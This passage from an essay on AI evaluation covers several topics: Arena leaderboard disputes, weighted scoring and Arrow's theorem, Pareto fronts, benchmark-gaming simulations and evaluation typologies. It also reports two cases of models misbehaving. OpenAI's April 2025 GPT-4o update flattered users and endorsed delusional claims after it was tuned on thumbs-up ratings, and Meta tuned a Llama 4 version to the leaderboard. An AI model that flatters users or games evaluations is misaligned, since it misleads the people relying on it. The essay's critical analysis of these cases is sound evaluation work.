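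Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can improve its rank by publishing only its higher score, even when the difference is noise.

The size of the effect is less clear. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A model with an 11-point lead wins less than 52% of the time.

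Arena is probably right that an advantage gained by luck fades with fresh votes. But if a company tests 27 versions and releases the one voters like best, part of its advantage will last because that version suits their taste. Arena considers this good, since the site helps developers find their best models. Whether it is good depends on how well voters' taste matches quality.

Singh and colleagues tested whether developers can train a model to suit the taste of Arena's visitors. They trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors, the copies had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% against a model from Meta. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

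Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human voters. But ArenaHard's results closely track the human ranking, so the experiment is decent evidence that developers can train models to do well on Arena. It is weaker evidence that such training doesn't help users, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model has become better at writing emails.

Llama 4 is a clearer example. Meta tuned a version of it for the leaderboard, and Surge AI reports that this version replied to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of an answer. Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. However, it sells human-rated data, so it has an interest in showing that volunteers judge badly. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that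 the team used different models for different benchmarks.

The voters also differ from typical users. They are disproportionately software developers, and in one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A visitor who is only trying out the site loses nothing by voting for a wrong answer that sounds confident.

Singh and colleagues also complained that fully open-source models had received only 8.9% of the site's data, while Arena put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this difference comes from how "open" is defined, since models that anyone can download but that are not fully open-source had received another 29.7%, which brings the researchers' total to 38.6%.

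Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena promised that if a company tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score provisional until the score had 2,000 new votes. This deals with luck in the most extreme cases. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Their proposal would also make it harder to tune a model to the voters.

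### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It also endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

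Before the release, OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it. Its managers gave the users' positive reactions more weight than the experts' doubts. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the old version.

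The A/B test probably measured accurately what people liked at the time. The mistake was to treat the result as evidence that the model was good for them. User feedback, which OpenAI was monitoring that weekend, also helped reveal the problem. People who had used the new version for a few days were better informed than people rating a single reply.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret what they first liked, but not when the product has changed what they want, because someone who depends on a chatbot's praise may stay satisfied for years. Users' satisfaction also doesn't measure harm to other people. If the chatbot encourages a man's anger at his sister, he may remain a happy customer while she suffers for it.

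OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over it even when A/B tests look good. This approach seems better. It protects users and the people around them, whether or not users enjoy the flattery, if the company keeps the promise when a popular update is ready.

### Which standard suits which decision

People's preferences are a good standard when they can judge the result, can easily change their minds and bear most of the consequences. Choices about tone, length, layout and the balance between speed and price usually meet these conditions. OpenAI's plan to let users choose between several default personalities does too, as long as the facts stay the same across personalities. A user who knowingly wants flattery is a harder case. Her preference deserves some weight if nobody else is affected, but it doesn't justify making flattery the default for 500 million people.

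Decisions to buy or deploy a system should depend mainly on needs, because the people who rely on it often can't see whether it works. The railway needs controllers who can do the job, whether or not its recruiters like using the software. It could compare the software's rankings with experts' assessments of the same applicants, and later with how well the new controllers perform. The recruiters' opinions are still useful evidence, since staff who dislike a tool may avoid using it.

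When a system can seriously harm people who never use it, limits that protect them should come before users' preferences. These people don't vote on Arena or answer customer surveys, so collecting more ratings won't help them. Developers are also poorly placed to speak for them. In a survey by Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to exaggerate the result, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Regulators and careful buyers can set the limits. For example, the railway should not use software that rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, even if every recruiter prefers it.

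## Combining conflicting criteria into one score

The railway can buy only one system, even if its managers care most about cost, its recruiters about speed and its passengers about safety. The usual way to turn several criteria into one number is a weighted sum:

S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Each c is a system's score on one criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. Each w is the weight of that criterion, and the weights usually add up to 1. A plain average gives each of the k criteria a weight of 1/k, even if no one chose those weights deliberately. If the list has three measures of accuracy and one of cost, accuracy gets three quarters of the total weight.

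### Three models and three sets of weights

Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Task success | Low cost | Avoidance of severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The weights here apply to task success, cost and severe errors, in that order. A laboratory that wants to publish the best result counts only task success, so its weights are (1, 0, 0). A firm that will operate the model uses (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The public affected by the model's decisions doesn't pay for it and worries mostly about severe errors, so its weights are (0.3, 0, 0.7).

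| Model | Laboratory | Operating firm | Affected public | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.90** | 0.36 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.56 | 0.27 + 0 + 0.42 = 0.69 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.32 + 0.28 + 0.14 = **0.74** | 0.24 + 0 + 0.49 = 0.73 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.28 + 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.71 | 0.21 + 0 + 0.665 = **0.875** | **0.75** |

The laboratory picks A, the firm picks B and the public picks C. They agree on every measurement, so a more accurate test wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

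The choice between B and C depends only on w₃, the weight given to severe errors. B leads by 0.10 on both task success and low cost, while C leads by 0.25 on severe errors. C therefore wins if 0.25w₃ is greater than 0.10(1 − w₃), which means w₃ must be more than 2/7, or about 29%. The firm sets w₃ at 20%, and in a plain average it is 33%. A buyer who can't name exact weights may still be able to say whether severe errors deserve more than 29%.

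The scale of each criterion also affects the result. Suppose a free model scores 1 for low cost and a model that costs $10 per task scores 0, so A costs $8, B $3 and C $4. If the benchmark's makers had set the zero at $100 instead, the three models would score 0.92, 0.97 and 0.96 for low cost. The firm's totals would be 0.848 for A, 0.848 for B and 0.854 for C, so C would win with the same prices and weights. The longer scale shrinks the differences between the cost scores, which has the same effect as giving cost a smaller weight.

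### Errors that cost different amounts

A plain accuracy score gives every error the same weight. Consider two models that each handle 1,000 cases, where a minor error costs $1 and a severe one costs $200:

| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 10 | 95% | 40 × $1 + 10 × $200 = $2,040 |
| Second model | 79 | 1 | 92% | 79 × $1 + 1 × $200 = $279 |

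The second model is less accurate but loses far less money. It makes 39 more minor errors and nine fewer severe ones, so it costs less whenever a severe error costs more than about 4.3 times (39/9) as much as a minor one. The exact cost of a severe error hardly matters here. The number of severe errors matters more, and the second model's single severe error in 1,000 cases is too little data to estimate its rate precisely. The true rate could be as high as 5.6 per 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would raise the model's expected loss to about $1,200.

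The dollar cost assigned to an error is usually the cost to whoever does the calculation. If a pharmacy's chatbot gets a dose wrong, the pharmacy may lose $200 in refunds and staff time, while the patient loses much more. Some effects, such as a change in what a person is able to do, are hard to price. For catastrophes, safety testers look at the worst case instead of the expected cost.

### Voting instead of adding

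Stakeholders who can't agree on weights could each rank the models and take a majority vote on each pair. In the example, B is a reasonable compromise because it beats both A and C by two votes to one. The firm and the public prefer it to A, and the laboratory and the firm prefer it to C.

But a small change can make the vote useless. If B's score for avoiding severe errors were 0.60 instead of 0.70, its total would fall to 0.72 for the firm, still just ahead of C, and to 0.66 for the public, now behind A. The rankings would be:

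| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | A | B | C |
| Operating firm | B | C | A |
| Affected public | C | A | B |

A now beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever model the stakeholders choose, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options and two voters, no method of merging rankings can meet all five of these conditions:

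1. The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
3. If every voter prefers X to Y, the merged ranking puts X above Y.
4. The order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks those two, and not on any third option.
5. There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the second condition. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy alone meets the first four, but only by making accuracy the dictator.

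Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings, so it doesn't apply to a weighted sum, which also uses the size of the differences. In the cyclic example, the stakeholders could add up their totals and choose C, which gets 2.285, compared with 2.18 for B and 2.15 for A. This assumes that 0.1 on the laboratory's scale matters as much as 0.1 on the public's, which is hard to check. Adding the totals also gives each stakeholder a reason to exaggerate.

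### Benchmarks as elections

A benchmark with many tasks has the same problem even if only one person uses it. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks. Others, such as Stanford's HELM, use only the models' rankings on each task and order models by how often each one beats another.

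In their example of the second kind, three models, here called P, Q and R, compete on nine tasks. Four tasks rank them P, Q, R; three rank them Q, R, P; and two rank them R, P, Q. Across all head-to-head comparisons, P and Q have ten wins each and R has seven. A fourth model, N, then enters and loses to Q on all nine tasks and to P on six. Q now leads P by 19 wins to 16 (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for P, a slip that doesn't affect the order), although every task still ranks P, Q and R as it did before. This breaks Arrow's fourth condition. A company could exploit this by submitting a weak model that always loses to its flagship but sometimes beats a rival.

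The same thing happens with real models. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 older models on history questions by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which it had previously outranked. Reversals like this occurred in 44 of 57 subjects.

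Averaging scores avoids this problem but is sensitive to scale. Zhang and Hardt calculated what would happen if some of a task's correct answers were random. Such noise leaves the order of the models on that task unchanged but shrinks the gaps between them, as the $100 scale did for cost. The more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more such changes could alter the final ranking. This correlation was 0.96 across seven benchmarks that average scores, plus artificial ones for comparison. It was 0.61 for eleven benchmarks that merge rankings, which were tested by adding weaker models. The researchers searched for the most disruptive changes, so an ordinary leaderboard will usually be more stable than these results suggest. Still, a benchmark maker who adds varied tasks to get a fuller picture should expect a less stable ranking.

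Gordienko and colleagues instead treated the criteria as voters and found cycles in real data. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects, but the search covered many groups of models and metrics, so this figure makes cycles sound more common than they are. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of nearly 199,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects. Many of those combinations used several nearly identical measures of accuracy, though. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the figure was 81%.

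These results don't contradict Arrow's theorem, whose first condition requires a method that works for every possible combination of rankings. Rankings based on real criteria often follow a pattern. For example, it may be possible to arrange the models in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and an odd number of voters with these preferences will never produce a cycle. In the original example, the line A, B, C works for all three stakeholders. When B gets worse at avoiding severe errors, the public prefers A to B, and no line works for all three.

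Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking first for a consistent majority ranking. If there isn't one, the evaluator looks for a model that beats every other model. If that fails too, the evaluator looks for a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, 40 had a consistent ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 had a shortlist. The procedure doesn't always narrow the choice, since the shortlist in the cyclic example is A, B and C.

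### Alternatives to a single score

Benchmark makers can also leave the criteria apart, or combine them only partly.

| Method | What someone has to decide | Result for the original A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | Which criteria to report | Three numbers per model and no winner |
| Pareto front | Which criteria to report | All three models remain |
| Minimum thresholds | How good is good enough on each criterion | A bar of 0.65 on severe errors removes A; a bar of 0.90 leaves only C |
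| Weights set by the user | How much each criterion matters to that user | A for the laboratory, B for the firm, C for the public |

Separate scores are the most transparent option because they let a reader see that A is expensive and that C fails more tasks. They are also the least convenient, since a manager comparing 40 models on six criteria would have to read 240 numbers.

A Pareto front shortens the list of models without assigning weights to the criteria. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The front consists of the models that no other model dominates. A fourth model with scores of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.65 would drop out, because B is better on all three criteria. Anyone who prefers higher scores on every criterion can accept that result.

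The Pareto front becomes less useful as criteria are added, because more models end up on it. If 100 models have unrelated scores on each criterion, about 5 of them will be on the front with two criteria, 14 with three and 44 with five. Real criteria tend to be related, which can make the front smaller or larger. However, the front can include good models that no weighted sum would rank first. Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on task success and low cost. The balanced model is on the front, but it never has the highest weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, it always gets 0.45, while one of the other two gets at least 0.5.

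Minimum thresholds, which Scriven called bars, stop a model's low price from making up for severe errors. However, models close to a bar pass or fail partly by luck, and developers get no credit for going well beyond it. An evaluator can reduce the second problem by weighting the criteria to compare the models that pass.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky favoured letting users set the weights, which suits people who are choosing a model for themselves. But when a firm chooses, the people affected by the model don't set the weights. Models should therefore first have to meet a minimum standard that protects those people, and the buyer can then use its own weights to choose among the models that meet it.

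### Taking the weights from surveys

*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes letting outsiders help set the weights. The framework, H-Bench, uses conjoint analysis, a method from market research. People compare imaginary systems, such as one that is 95% accurate and takes ten seconds to answer and one that is 90% accurate and takes one second. From many such comparisons, an analyst estimates how much people value each level of accuracy or speed.

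H-Bench converts these values into weights for each group and can then average them across groups. The combined weight for criterion k is Σaₕwₕₖ / Σaₕ, where wₕₖ is the weight group h gives the criterion and aₕ is that group's importance. The full framework also lets criteria influence one another. An ordinary leaderboard is a special case of this framework.

If the laboratory, the firm and the public count equally, the combined weights in the original example are 0.57, 0.13 and 0.30, and C narrowly beats B, 0.762 to 0.757. If the firm counts double, the weight on severe errors falls to 0.275, just under 2/7, and B wins. Waggoner mentions population size and institutional priority as possible ways to decide how much each group counts. Population size would probably favour the public, and institutional priority the firm. H-Bench therefore replaces an argument about criteria with one about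 whose opinion counts, though it at least makes the answer visible.

The weights can change as new surveys come in. Each update moves a weight part of the way towards the value implied by the latest survey. With a step of 10%, a weight of 0.70 would become 0.72 if a new survey implied 0.90. The update also has a technical part, meant to keep one criterion from dominating the score. In the version Waggoner calls a common choice, this part raises the weight of any criterion on which the tested model does worse than its own average. This could give weight to a criterion that no stakeholder cares about.

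The way H-Bench measures a criterion's importance to a group needs fixing. It adds up the values of all the criterion's levels, but analysts often scale those values to sum to zero, which would make every criterion appear equally important. Market researchers normally use the difference between the values of the best and worst levels instead, and H-Bench could do the same.

Waggoner presents no empirical results and leaves the two hardest parts of the problem for later work: groups with conflicting priorities, and strict limits on particular metrics. Like user ratings, the surveys record preferences, so they have the same weaknesses, but they can include people who will never use the system.

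### How developers respond to the weights

Once a benchmark becomes influential, developers work on whatever it weights heavily. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulation with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Language models make the decisions of the developers, regulator and funders in one version, and fixed rules do in another.

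Each developer's model has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus some noise. Consumers' satisfaction is also a sum of these abilities, weighted by their needs. Together, the 13 benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than consumers do. Over 40 simulated months, developers learn roughly how the benchmarks weight each ability and invest accordingly. The study then compares each score with the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match that benchmark.

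A standard remedy for gaming is to keep the test tasks private. In the simulation, when all the benchmarks were private instead of public, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten of the 13. In all ten runs with language models, it widened on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The reason is that the private tasks had slightly different weights from the public ones. The clinical benchmark mainly tests knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to reasoning. Developers had improved reasoning more because the other benchmarks rewarded it. If a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning, moving 0.2 of the weight from knowledge to reasoning raises its overall score by 0.04 without making it more useful to doctors who need medical knowledge. When the private tasks kept the public weights, the stable pattern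 disappeared. A benchmark maker who hides tasks should check that the hidden set has the same mix as the public one.

Dave and colleagues offer their results as hypotheses. They set the benchmarks' weights and the direction of the private changes by hand, and did not test whether any real benchmark shifts this way. They also estimated consumers' needs from evidence about each profession, without checking the estimates against what users report. When they counted only consumers with a strong need for safety, the result reversed for four of the 13 benchmarks. In the rule-based version, the clinical and legal gaps never widened if the first benchmarks included one for specialist knowledge. They conclude that there is "no neutral benchmark suite". Any set of benchmarks gives some abilities more weight than others, which supports this conclusion, but their simulation can't prove it about the real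 market.

### When people disagree about which direction is better

In the examples so far, everyone wants more of each criterion or is indifferent to it, but some stakeholders want a model to have less hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of tasks, while the released model solved 81%.

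That difference benefits anyone whose systems a criminal might attack, but hurts a hospital that checks its own ageing software. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help more organisations secure software that gets little attention. If the hospital gave the hacking score a weight of 0.5 and a likely victim gave it −0.5, the average would be zero, and hacking ability would not count in the benchmark even though both care about it a great deal.

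Moonshot in effect set a ceiling on cyber capability instead of giving it a weight in the score. It said it aimed not to release open model weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Moonshot's model would have scored well above that without the cuts, and the released version scored below it. The cuts worked by this standard, although the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%. A ceiling tied to rivals' models also rises whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model.

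Ideally, a developer would remove the skills attackers need and keep those defenders need. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering training data can do this when the two sets of skills are closely intertwined. Moonshot did keep the general coding skills that ordinary programmers use. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

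The public's gain may not last if users can train the missing skills back in. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, because it is harder to teach a model dangerous material that it never saw in pretraining. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. If K3's pretraining data included the hacking material, the evidence for durability applies less well, and a determined attacker may recover some of those 9.5 points.

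## Typologies of evaluation approaches and what they explain

Weights can only combine criteria already on the list, so if nobody lists harm to rejected applicants, the railway's score will leave it out however the criteria are weighted. Programme evaluators have produced several typologies, which sort evaluations by some principle, such as where their criteria come from. A typology does more than sort evaluations if it lets someone classify a benchmark from its design alone and work out what the score will probably miss.

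### Sorting by the source of the criteria

Vedung (1997) and Hanne Foss Hansen (2005) sorted evaluation models largely by who or what supplies the criteria. Calidoni-Lundberg combined their schemes in *Evaluation* (2006), a working paper for a Swedish government institute. The table adds AI counterparts.

| Model | Source of criteria | Typical blind spot | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal attainment | The goals that the makers announced | Side effects, and goals that are too easy | GSM8K, as a test of multi-step reasoning |
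| Effects | Everything the system changes, intended or not | Rare and delayed effects | A trial of people working with and without an AI system |
| Client-oriented | The wishes of clients or users | Faults that users can't see, and harm to others | Arena's votes |
| Stakeholder | The concerns of several affected groups | Groups that nobody invited | H-Bench's surveys |
| Peer review | The standards of a profession | Needs that the profession overlooks | GDPval's expert graders |
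| Economic | Results in relation to cost | Harm that doesn't appear in the accounts | Cost per task on AA-Briefcase |

Calidoni-Lundberg points out that under goal attainment, anyone can look more effective by promising less. A developer who promises that its software will answer 70% of the furniture shop's emails correctly, and reaches 77%, beats its goal. A rival that promises 95% and reaches 90% misses its goal, though it would give the shop's customers more correct replies.

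Machine-learning researchers mostly work within this model. In *Benchmarking Culture*, Benjamin Recht explains that he and Deborah Raji adapted a definition from the programme evaluator Peter Rossi for a course they taught. They define evaluation as measuring the difference between the expectations people have articulated for a system and its actual performance. This definition leaves out expectations that nobody articulated, such as that an assistant shouldn't make students lose their friends.

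Economic models can also be misleading. Suppose one system solves 360 of the shop's 400 emails for $36, or 10 cents each, and another solves 200 for $10, or 5 cents each. The second costs less per solved email, but if staff have to answer the rest at $4 each, the full bill is $196 with the first system and $810 with the second. Calidoni-Lundberg adds a more basic objection that cost figures don't show whether a programme caused the results it is paying for.

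Accounts of the client-oriented model disagree about who the client is. In *5.3 An alternative classification of evaluation approaches* (2013), a textbook-style summary of Hansen's article, the client is whoever commissioned the evaluation. For Calidoni-Lundberg, the term covers the clients and users of the programme itself. In AI these are often different people. The railway's managers would commission a test of the ranking software, but its recruiters would use the software. A benchmark maker who takes criteria "from the client" therefore has to say which one.

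Robert Stake went further than most in letting people around a programme set the questions. Calidoni-Lundberg describes his responsive evaluation as an early reaction to a serious drawback of traditional evaluation, whose reports many people never used or even read. Stake wrote in 1973 that his approach "sacrifices some precision in measurement" in the hope of more useful findings. At the railway, a responsive evaluator might start with the recruiters' worry about rework. If they noticed in the second week that the software marked down applicants with career gaps, she would start counting those cases. A benchmark maker can't change the tasks like this without making earlier scores incomparable with later ones. But nobody could use her findings to compare the railway's software with a product that another company had evaluated in its own way.

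The sociologist Carol Weiss traces official American support for the stakeholder approach to the same dissatisfaction. Critics had been complaining about evaluation for more than twenty years by the time the National Institute of Education adopted the approach. She remarks that papers criticising evaluation sometimes seemed to outnumber papers reporting results.

### Choosing among the models

Hansen also lists three kinds of model that don't depend mainly on whose criteria count. In a process model, the evaluator looks for the point at which something goes wrong, as the developer does when it studies the 16 defect reports that System A got wrong. A systems model covers the whole operation, such as the railway's recruiters and software together. A programme theory model tests the steps that are supposed to lead from an activity to its intended benefit. For the furniture shop, the steps might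 be that the software offers the right solution, the customer understands it and acts on it, and the chair stops wobbling. A benchmark that compares replies with a reference tests only the first step.

Hansen discussed three ways to choose an evaluation model, based on the purpose of the evaluation, what the thing being evaluated allows, or the problem it is meant to solve, and considered them incompatible. In the railway example, they could lead to different models. Managers who want to control a supplier would choose goal attainment, because they can write the goal into a contract. But if half of them bought the software to save time and the other half to find safer controllers, they have no agreed goal to test, so a stakeholder model would be more practical. An evaluator who starts from the problem, which is that trains need competent controllers, would use an effects model and track the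 new controllers' performance.

The problem is probably the best starting point when safety is at stake, since a contract or a compromise among managers could leave the passengers out. It is also the slowest starting point, and according to the summary of Hansen's article, programme theory may be unrealistic when a problem is tangled up with many other processes, as is the case in most office work.

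The choice of evaluation approach can also affect what people do with the results. *Evaluation of Large-Scale Public-Sector Reforms* (Breidahl, Gjelstrup, Hansen and colleagues, 2017) compares evaluations of two big reforms. In Norway, outside academics studied a reform of the labour and welfare administration and produced about 87 reports and articles, which mainly added to knowledge and public debate. In Denmark, the main stakeholders evaluated a local government reform themselves and produced 13 reports, and the government then used the results to move some tasks between levels of administration.

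This compares two countries, so something other than how the evaluations are organised may explain the difference. Still, it suggests a trade-off for AI, because companies that help design a benchmark will probably be more willing to act on it but will also be helping to judge their own work.

### Sorting by whether a study judges value

Stufflebeam and his colleague William Webster published a blunter typology in 1980, which sorts studies by how they deal with the question of worth. A pseudo-evaluation promotes a good or bad view of something regardless of its worth. A quasi-evaluation answers a question that may or may not bear on worth. A true evaluation aims mainly to judge worth. "True" describes this aim rather than the quality of the work, so a careful quasi-evaluation can be far more reliable than a sloppy true evaluation.

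Two years earlier, Ernest House had sorted approaches by how evaluators claim to know things, through objective measurement or through experience and judgement, and by whether they serve managers and professionals or the wider public. Combining the two schemes gives 15 approaches, of which two are pseudo-evaluations, six are quasi-evaluations and seven are true evaluations. Stufflebeam (1999), in *Foundational Models for 21st Century Program Evaluation*, later assessed 22 approaches and again singled out two that people often use to misrepresent a programme. Six of the original 15 have fairly clear counterparts in AI:

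| Type | Group | Purpose | Main weakness | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public relations | Pseudo | Create a good public image | Unbalanced reporting | Perhaps a launch-day score table |
| Testing | Quasi | Compare scores with those of others | The test may be a poor sample of what matters | MMLU |
| Objectives-based | Quasi | Compare results with stated objectives | The objectives may be too narrow | Moonshot's comparison of its model's hacking score with rivals' |
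| Consumer-oriented | True | Compare products for the people who use them | Needs credible and competent evaluators | Artificial Analysis' rankings |
| Accreditation | True | Approve something under set standards | Neglects outcomes | AILuminate's safety grades |
| Client-centred | True | Help people in one setting judge what they use | Little credibility with outsiders | The railway's own study |

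House's question about whom an evaluation serves separates some of these approaches further. Testing and accreditation mostly serve managers and professionals, while consumer-oriented and client-centred studies serve the wider public. According to a textbook supplement, *Table of evaluation models*, staff who expect only criticism from consumer-oriented evaluators may become defensive, which makes accurate information harder to get. This matters in AI because outside evaluators often depend on developers for access.

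### Is a launch-day score table public relations?

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores in which the new model beats its rivals. This is arguably public relations, because the company chooses the benchmarks, the rivals and the test setup, and publishes the table when it most wants attention. In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht calls OpenAI's GPT-4 report "a press release formatted like a paper" and notes that OpenAI used it to boast about the model's answers on standardised tests.

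The argument against classing the table as a public-relations study is that such a study presents a good image regardless of the truth, whereas a worse model would usually get lower benchmark scores. People outside the company wrote many of the tests, and outsiders can often rerun them. On this view, the table is a quasi-evaluation because it comes from a testing programme, and its figures can be accurate even if the company published them to look good.

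A company can mislead readers with accurate benchmark results by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its main rival, and its maker runs both on 20 benchmarks. On each one, the new model has a 50% chance of coming out ahead, independently of the others. It has about an 87% chance of winning at least eight, so the company can very probably publish a table of eight wins. Results on real benchmarks tend to be correlated, so the odds would differ, but the company would still have some freedom to select.

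The individual scores are therefore best classed as testing, and the table as public relations unless the company chose the benchmarks before it saw the results. If the table includes several benchmarks on which the company's model lost, that is some evidence that the company chose them beforehand. Either way, the table isn't a true evaluation, because it doesn't show what anyone needs from the model or how good the model has to be. Buyers may use the table as if it were a consumer-oriented comparison, but the main reason to trust such comparisons is that the evaluator is independent.

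### Six paradigms of AI evaluation

Burden and colleagues sorted AI evaluations by what their creators want to find out, what methods they use and which research community they belong to. They labelled each paper by features such as where its tasks came from and whether it reports averages or extremes, then identified six paradigms, or families of studies with similar aims and methods.

| Paradigm | Method | Papers | Main limitation |
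|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Give many systems the same tasks and compare averages | 72 | Models may have trained on the tasks, and results depend on which tasks the makers chose |
| Exploratory | Form a hypothesis about a system's behaviour and design tasks to test it | 18 | Narrow tests are hard to combine into a general picture |
| Construct-oriented | Infer an underlying ability from answers, often with methods from psychology | 15 | Theories about people may not fit AI |
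| Evals | Look for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often by red-teaming | 13 | A failure to find flaws doesn't show that a system is safe |
| TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) | Establish limits on how a system can behave | 10 | Testers need to understand the system's workings, and often don't |
| Real-world impact | Measure what changes when people use a system | 4 | Trials with people are slow and raise ethical constraints |

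The same model can look quite different in each paradigm. A benchmark maker might report that the model answers 90% of factual questions correctly. An exploratory researcher might ask whether a model that has learned "A is B" can also work out that "B is A", and would use the score only as evidence on that question. In a study of real-world impact, human reviewers rated research ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but less feasible. A laboratory manager would make different decisions based on the novelty ratings than on the feasibility ratings, and a test with one right answer per question would not have produced either rating.

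Only four of the papers, about 3%, studied real-world impact. This share can't be generalized to all AI evaluation, because the researchers chose papers for variety, concentrated on recent work, and probably missed trials in medical and economics journals. But choosing for variety should have favored rare paradigms such as impact studies, and the researchers still found 18 benchmarking papers for each one. This suggests that AI researchers have much more evidence about systems' benchmark scores than about their real-world effects.

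### Compass and certificate

In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo classifies uses of a score rather than evaluations. People use a benchmark as a compass to find out which of two models is better, or whether last week's changes helped. They use it as a certificate to decide whether a model is good enough to trust. The compass corresponds to everyday formative evaluation and the certificate to the most demanding summative evaluation. Koyejo stresses that neither role is a property of a dataset, so the same benchmark can be a good compass and a bad certificate.

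The best-known evidence for this comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, around the same time, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then tested many existing models on 10,000 new images.

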